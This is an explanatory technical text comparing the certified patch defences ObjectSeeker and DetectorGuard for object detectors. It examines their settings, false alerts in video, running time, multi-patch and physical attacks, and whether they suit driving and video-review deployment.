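Neither defence changes the base detector, so an engineer adopting one mainly has to choose these settings. Xiang and colleagues plot clean AP and certified recall against each setting on a validation set (labelled images kept apart from the test set) and pick a reasonable point on the curves. They chose their defaults because these lowered clean AP by only about 1% on the validation images. The small loss was therefore a target, and the certified recall is what they could achieve within it.

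To check that the settings did not depend on the particular images, they split the VOC test data at random into two halves and found almost identical curves. Both halves contain the same kind of photograph, so this is weak evidence that the settings would work with a new camera or in a new city. The KITTI results are better evidence, because the defence settings from VOC lost at most 0.3 points when reused on driving images.

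Changing the detector requires more care because the rule that sets $\gamma_m$ has two parameters, which Xiang and colleagues adjust for each combination of detector and dataset. If the threshold for base boxes is 0.5, a masked box from YOLOR needs a confidence above 0.9 on VOC but only 0.75 on COCO. For Swin, the thresholds are 0.8 on VOC and 0.9 on COCO.

The engineer should tune with the real base detector, because a threshold chosen with a perfect one can produce more false alerts than expected. Xiang and Mittal set DetectorGuard's threshold to $\theta = 32$ on VOC to keep false alerts below 1% with the perfect clean detector. The same setting produced false alerts on 4.0% of images with YOLOv4 and 2.9% with Faster R-CNN.

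A sensible procedure is to first decide how much clean performance the application can lose at the confidence threshold it will use. The engineer then tries combinations of settings on the validation set, discards those that lose more than this, and keeps the one with the highest certified recall for the relevant patches and value of $T$. The final figures should be measured on separate test images. If the images come from video, each recording should go entirely into either the validation set or the test set, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

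### Is the robustness nearly free?

Xiang and Mittal call DetectorGuard's robustness "free", and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim. The description is fair by comparison with other methods. Xiang and Mittal note that adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked images, lowered clean AP on VOC by about 26%. The certified multi-label classifier *PatchDEMUX* keeps about 94% of its undefended AP on COCO, while ObjectSeeker with YOLOR keeps 98.6%, although the two perform different tasks.

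A test by another group suggests that the loss of about 1% on clean images does not hold for every detector. *PAD* (2024), which proposes a defence without certificates, includes ObjectSeeker in a comparison on 288 photographs of pedestrians. On clean images, ObjectSeeker lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 96.1% to 96.0% and that of YOLOv3 from 96.4% to 95.8%. The mAP of YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, fell from 95.7% to 91.6%. This larger drop could be due to a confidence rule that does not suit YOLOv5s or to the detector's weaker ability to recognise partly hidden people.

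AP0.5 also doesn't measure how accurately the boxes fit. A box of the right size counts as correct even if it is displaced by almost a third of its width. COCO's standard score averages AP over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, but the evaluations of both defences report clean AP only at 0.5. DetectorGuard cannot make boxes less accurate, because it returns either the base detector's boxes unchanged or nothing. ObjectSeeker could, because a box merged from several partial views may pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.75.

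AP also does not show how a detector performs at the single confidence threshold used in deployment. ObjectSeeker's precision is lower than the base detector's in the high-precision range, where many operators will want to run their systems. Even a small drop in this range produces a large relative increase in errors. If precision falls from 95% to 93.5%, the number of false boxes per 100 correct ones rises by about a third, from 5.3 to 7.0. To judge how much a defense hurts performance on clean images in a particular use, an engineer needs precision and recall at the chosen threshold and, for DetectorGuard, the false alert rate.

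### False alerts in video

A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 1,500 frames a minute. If DetectorGuard checks every frame, its published false alert rates correspond to these averages:

| Base detector and dataset | False alert rate | Alerts per minute |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC (rerun) | 5.2% | 78 |
| YOLOv4, VOC | 4.0% | 60 |
| YOLOv4, KITTI | 1.7% | about 26 |
| YOLOv4, COCO | 1.6% | 24 |
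| Perfect clean detector, VOC | 0.9% | about 14 |
| YOLOR, KITTI (rerun) | 0.2% | 3 |

These averages assume that the video resembles the test images, but not that its frames are independent. Independence does affect how the alerts are spread over time. If the frames were independent, a rate of 4.0% would make a minute without alerts practically impossible. In real video, neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a parked van that causes a classifier error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The 60 alerts might then form one unbroken run of 2.4 seconds, followed by a long quiet period. A driver would experience that very differently from an interruption every second, though the false alert rate is the same.

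KITTI is the closest of the three datasets to what a car's camera records, but its false-alert rates are uncertain. The rerun's 0.2% is about three alerts in some 1,500 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.6%. A car maker that accepted one false alert an hour would need a rate of about 0.001%. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to test roughly 270,000 independent frames without a single alert.

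Xiang and Mittal suggest running the defence on only some of the frames to reduce the number of alerts. Checking every fifth frame would lower 60 alerts a minute to 12 but leave the other four unprotected. The system could also warn the driver only when an alert persists for several frames. This would suppress isolated false alerts, but an attacker could reset the count by letting the base detector detect a sliver of the pedestrian every few frames. DetectorGuard's certificate permits such a detection in place of an alert, so the driver might never receive a warning.

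ObjectSeeker doesn't raise alerts, but its leftover boxes also add up in video. If each frame contains five correct boxes and precision falls from 95% to 93.5%, the system outputs nearly 130 more false boxes a minute. The correct boxes remain, so a tracker that ignores objects seen in only one or two frames could remove many of the false ones. It would be less effective against a false box that reappears in the same place over many frames.

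## Judging whether a certified detector can be deployed

A certified detector that works well on test images may still run too slowly for a moving car, or encounter patches outside its threat model. The car's other software may also mishandle the detector's output. An engineer has to check all of this before relying on its certified recall.

### Running time and hardware

At its default setting of $k = 30$, ObjectSeeker runs its base detector 121 times per image, compared with once for an undefended detector. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster setup with $k = 10$, which needs 41 runs. With YOLOR and an image size of 1,280 pixels, one NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card took 770.6 ms per image. Splitting the masked images across eight cards reduced the time to 117.4 ms, and shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced it further, to 39.6 ms.

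DetectorGuard runs two networks of similar cost, so it roughly doubles the computation. On VOC, Xiang and Mittal measured 54.0 ms for YOLOv4, 48.5 ms for the objectness predictor and 0.2 ms for the comparison. On one card these times add up, while two cards can run the networks side by side. The last column of the table gives the distance a car covers at 50 km/h while it waits for the result:

| Defence | Cards | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
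|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker, $k = 10$, 1,280 pixels | 1 | 770.6 ms | 10.7 m |
| ObjectSeeker, $k = 10$, 1,280 pixels | 8 | 117.4 ms | 1.6 m |
| ObjectSeeker, $k = 10$, 640 pixels | 8 | 39.6 ms | 0.6 m |
| DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 | 1 | 102.7 ms | 1.4 m |
| DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 | 2 | 54.2 ms | 0.8 m |

The two defences used different base detectors in separate tests, so the table gives only a rough comparison. If ObjectSeeker's time grows in proportion to the number of detector runs, the default $k = 30$ would take about 2.3 seconds per image on one card. With eight cards and the smaller images, it would take about 117 ms per image, so it would process fewer than nine frames a second.

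Using fewer lines and smaller images together lowers certified recall on VOC by only half a point when the patch is far from the object. Fewer lines leave wider gaps, which should lower recall more when the patch is on or beside the object. An engineer who expects such patches should rerun the certifier with these faster settings before adopting them.

Expressing a vehicle's or camera's hardware budget in detector runs per frame makes it easier to compare with these computing requirements. Suppose a car's computer can run the base detector 600 times a second and has to process six cameras at 25 frames a second. That leaves four runs per frame, enough for DetectorGuard but far too few for ObjectSeeker. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certifies more objects when the budget is below about 20 times the computation of the base detector, and ObjectSeeker certifies more above that.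 Extra cards help DetectorGuard less than ObjectSeeker, since DetectorGuard has only two networks to run in parallel.

In their survey of certified defences, Xiang and colleagues put the overhead of the best ones at 10 to 100 times and warn that this may rule them out for real-time systems such as autonomous vehicles. They ask whether a method that needs less computation could approximate the result for each masked image. ObjectSeeker's proof would still hold only if the approximation used only the visible pixels. Reusing features from the full image would save time, but the patch may already have influenced those features.

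### More than one patch

If posters hang on both sides of a pedestrian, any single mask that removes both also removes the pedestrian. Two masks together can blank out everything left of one line and everything right of another, leaving a vertical band with the pedestrian in it. ObjectSeeker's proof still works with these combined masks, but the designer has to choose them before deployment. The deployed system therefore depends on the assumed number of patches, but not on their size or shape.

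The number of different masked images with up to two masks is

$$4k + k(k-1) + 4k^2 = 5k^2 + 3k.$$

The first term counts single masks, the second pairs that leave a vertical or horizontal band, and the third pairs that combine a vertical and a horizontal cut. This gives 530 masked images with $k = 10$ and 4,590 with $k = 30$. Even with $k = 10$, the detector has to run 13 times as often as it does for one patch, so the 39.6 ms on eight cards would grow to about half a second.

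Allowing more masks increases the number of images only up to a limit, because the visible part is always a rectangle and four masks are enough to set all four of its sides. With $k = 10$, there are 4,356 rectangles, including the full image. These would handle any number of patches, as long as one rectangle shows a recognisable part of the object and no patch.

Xiang and colleagues tried the two-mask version with $k = 10$ on 200 VOC images, against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image:

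| | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch of 1%, full test set, $k = 30$ | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Two patches of 0.5%, 200 images, $k = 10$ | 51.7% | 24.6% | 5.1% |

The attacker covers the same total area in both rows, so splitting the patch seems to help the attacker considerably when both parts can be near the object. Some of the difference may come from the smaller $k$ and the smaller sample. If the 200 images contain about 480 objects, the 51.7% has a margin of error of at least 4.5 points.

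The two-patch figures are also only upper bounds on certified recall for the tested images, because Xiang and colleagues checked just one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch locations. An image of 600 by 1,000 pixels has more than $10^{11}$ such pairs, and an object that passes all the sampled pairs may fail at another.

However, an exact check looks feasible. Two patch locations are equivalent for the certifier if the same lines pass on each side of the patch. With ten lines in each direction, a patch has at most 21 distinct positions along each axis, or 441 in total. This gives fewer than 100,000 pairs of positions. The certifier could run the detector once on each of the 530 masked images and then look up the results for each pair. Reporting far-, close- and over-patches separately would add some cases, because the object's edges would then matter too.

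DetectorGuard uses the same inference procedure for several patches as for one, so its running time stays the same. In Xiang and Mittal's 50-image trial with a perfect clean detector, it certified 22.4% of objects against one 32-by-32-pixel close-patch and 8.7% against one over-patch of the same size. With two 24-by-24-pixel patches, which have only slightly more total area, these figures fell to 18.6% and 3.1%.

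Xiang and Mittal argue that several patches have to be near the object to do much harm, so they will also be near each other, and one larger patch could cover them all. This works for two stickers side by side on a car door, but not for stickers on the front and rear of the car, since a single patch covering both would also hide most of the car.

If an attacker uses two patches against an ObjectSeeker system built for one, the one-patch certificates no longer apply. The defence may still recover the object when both patches lie on the same side of some line and enough of the object remains on the other side. An engineer can rerun the certifier for two patches to measure how often this happens.

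### Printed patches in a real street

When a car halves its distance to a poster, the poster takes up four times as much of the image. A poster that covers 0.25% of the image at 20 metres covers 1% at 10 metres and 4% at 5 metres, so a certificate against a 1% patch applies only when the poster is at least 10 metres away. The engineer has to decide the shortest distance at which the car still depends on the detector before choosing a patch size for certification.

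The camera's distance from the object also affects whether a patch counts as a far-patch or a close-patch. Suppose a poster hangs 2 metres to the side of a pedestrian, and a car's camera has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. At a distance of $d$ metres, the image is about $1.15d$ metres wide, and a far-patch must be more than a tenth of that width away from the object. The poster is therefore a far-patch only when the car is within about 17 metres of the pedestrian, which at 50 km/h is the last 1.2 seconds of the approach. Until then it is a close-patch, and ObjectSeeker certifies many fewer objects in KITTI against close-patches than against far-patches.

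The certificates are also stricter than real conditions require. Xiang and colleagues didn't model printing or lighting, and they let the attacker give every pixel in the patch any value from 0 to 1. The proof therefore covers any values the camera records inside the patch. But a printer can't reproduce all of those colours, and sunlight, shadows and camera noise change the ones it can. Some uncertified objects may therefore be safe from any printed patch, because the attack that defeats the proof requires colours that such a patch couldn't produce on camera.

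A certificate's guarantee covers only changes made by the patch. The certifier starts from a clean photograph taken in particular light, so a pedestrian certified at noon may not be certified at dusk. A patch can also affect pixels beyond its edges, as when a glossy print reflects sunlight onto the object beside it or image compression blends neighbouring pixels. If the effect reaches only slightly past the edges, the engineer can allow for it by certifying against a patch slightly larger than the print, but glare across the whole lens falls outside the threat model.

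### Alerts and skipped frames

If a car hands control to its driver whenever DetectorGuard raises an alert, an attacker might be able to trigger a handover in every passing car by putting a poster beside a busy road. After an alert, a delivery robot would have to slow down and rely on other sensors, and a security camera could save the footage and notify a guard.

The car can still use the base detector's boxes when it receives an alert. DetectorGuard's certificate guarantees a box on the object or an alert, and passing on the boxes with the alert still satisfies it. The car could keep avoiding the obstacles it has found while treating the rest of the road as uncertain. Some of the boxes may be false, but the attacker can already add false boxes without causing an alert.

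Running the defence on only some of the frames saves computation but delays detection. ObjectSeeker with $k = 10$ takes 771 ms per full-resolution image on one card, so it could process every 20th frame of a 25-frame-per-second video, or one every 0.8 seconds. A pedestrian who steps into view just after one of these frames could go undetected for about 1.6 seconds, which is up to 0.8 seconds until the next processed frame plus 0.77 seconds to process it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 22 metres in that time. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 2.4 metres, which may be acceptable.

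### Tracking and planning

A detector's boxes pass through a tracker and a planner before a car brakes. The tracker links boxes from successive frames into objects and estimates their speeds, and the planner chooses a path. Xiang and colleagues point out in the survey that existing certificates cover only part of the perception system, and they ask whether certifying a whole vehicle would be easier or harder. It might be easier if several robust modules can back each other up, for instance by using depth measurements where the camera is unreliable, but the complexity of the whole system could make a proof harder.

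The weak guarantee on box position creates a problem for tracking. Suppose a stationary pedestrian spans pixels 200 to 400, with a certificate at $T = 0$. Under attack, ObjectSeeker might return a box from 200 to 260 in one frame and a box from 340 to 400 in the next, 0.04 seconds later. Both boxes satisfy the certificate, but the centre has jumped 140 pixels. The tracker may estimate a very high speed for the pedestrian, or start a new track in each frame and never confirm any of them. The planner could then fail to respond to the pedestrian, even though the detector found them in every frame.

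A guarantee for the whole system would have to connect the detector's certificates to the stages that use its output, such as the tracker. If the tracker confirms an object after three matching detections in five frames, the engineer would need certificates for at least three of those frames, with boxes close enough to match. ObjectSeeker's IoU variant comes closer to meeting this requirement because it limits how far a box can stray, but only against patches far from the object. The engineer would also have to show that false boxes cannot pull the track away from the object.

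Certified recall on separate photographs can't be used to estimate how often this would succeed. If 50% of objects have certificates, each pedestrian might have one in half of the frames, or half of the pedestrians might have one in every frame while the rest have none. Testing on labelled video would distinguish these cases.

### Attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions. Later tests suggest such attacks don't work reliably on every car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They computed the patches on two publicly available detectors, attached them to stop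 signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and drove past at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop sign function of the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three failures in three runs don't prove much about any one combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, but consistent failures across so many combinations are more convincing.

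Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is one reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign. They also tested attacks on research models, giving the attackers full knowledge of the detector. Taking memory into account lowered one attack's success rate from 56.8% to 6.6% and another's from 87.1% to 45.1%.

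Memory can't fully explain the low success rate on commercial cars, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the car that two attacks defeated had it. The low success rate also doesn't replace a certificate, because these attackers had no access to the cars' models, while ObjectSeeker's and DetectorGuard's certificates cover attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

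Memory would make a certified detector more useful for signs, because a few good detections during the approach could be enough. It helps less with pedestrians, because they move. Memory also makes false signs more dangerous, since a sign that appeared only briefly can stay in the car's memory. With memory taken into account, the false-sign version of one attack succeeded in 87.6% of cases when the attacker knew the detector and 64.2% when the attacker didn't. Since the certificates don't limit false boxes, combining ObjectSeeker or DetectorGuard with memory could make a car more vulnerable to false signs.

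In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues envision certifiable robustness as a future standard for designing and manufacturing AI-powered vehicles. A useful standard would have to specify the patch sizes and locations, the required overlap, the clean recall and the distances at which the guarantee must hold. Without these, a manufacturer could report its far-patch figure and omit the much lower one for patches on the object.

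### Adding an uncertified defence

An uncertified defence such as NutNet may stop more of the patches that attackers use, although its AP0.5 under attack can't be compared directly with certified recall.

The engineer can sometimes combine ObjectSeeker with a detector trained to resist patches, because ObjectSeeker's proof makes no assumptions about the base detector. Replacing YOLOR with such a detector might protect more of the objects without certificates. However, the combined system has to be deterministic, because the proof relies on getting the same boxes from the masked attacked image as from the masked clean image, and a defence with random components may not return the same boxes. The engineer would also have to remeasure clean precision and certified recall, because a detector that resists patches may be worse at recognising partly hidden objects.

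### Decision for offline video review

Suppose a security team wants to search an hour of recorded video for people its detector missed. Xiang and colleagues suggest this kind of use because recorded video doesn't need to be processed in real time. If the team checks five frames from each second of video, it has 18,000 frames to process. With $k = 30$ and full-size images, this would take about 11 hours on one A4000 card or 1.7 hours on eight. Protecting against two patches with $k = 10$ would take about 50 hours on one card or 7.6 hours on eight.

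A person wearing a patterned shirt is an over-patch case, for which ObjectSeeker with YOLOR certified only 18% of VOC objects. ObjectSeeker is still useful here because it keeps all the base detector's boxes and can find people the base detector missed. The reviewer looks at the frame anyway, so $T = 0$ is enough.

The main drawback is the time reviewers spend dismissing false boxes. If each frame contains five correct boxes and precision falls from 95% to 93.5%, the hour of video produces about 1,500 additional false boxes. At two seconds per box, this would take a reviewer about 50 minutes, or less if the same error repeats over many frames.

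The team should use ObjectSeeker for this task, after measuring certified recall on a labelled sample of its own footage. It should not treat an empty result as proof that nobody was there.

### Decision for a driving system

Suppose a car maker wants to protect pedestrian detection at 50 km/h, using one forward camera that records 25 frames a second. ObjectSeeker would have 40 ms per frame. Its fastest published setup takes 39.6 ms but needs eight graphics cards per camera. On one card, it could check only every 20th frame at full resolution, and the car could travel up to 22 metres during the delay, as calculated above.

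DetectorGuard is easier to run in a car. On KITTI with YOLOv4, it takes about 101 ms per frame on one graphics card or 56 ms on two (roughly 10 or 18 frames a second). But it certified only 10.9% of objects against close-patches and 2.1% against over-patches, and it would raise about 26 false alerts a minute if it checked every frame.

On these figures, the car maker should not use either defence as the safeguard against collisions. ObjectSeeker could still run on a single card as a secondary check. If it finds a pedestrian that the base detector missed, the car could slow down once radar or lidar confirms that something is there. Waiting for this confirmation would keep the car from braking for false boxes.

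To take on a stronger role, ObjectSeeker would have to finish within 40 ms on the car's own computer, with settings that still certify most pedestrians at braking distance against close- and over-patches. The car maker would also have to test the complete system on attacked video to check that the tracker keeps the recovered pedestrians and the car brakes in time.
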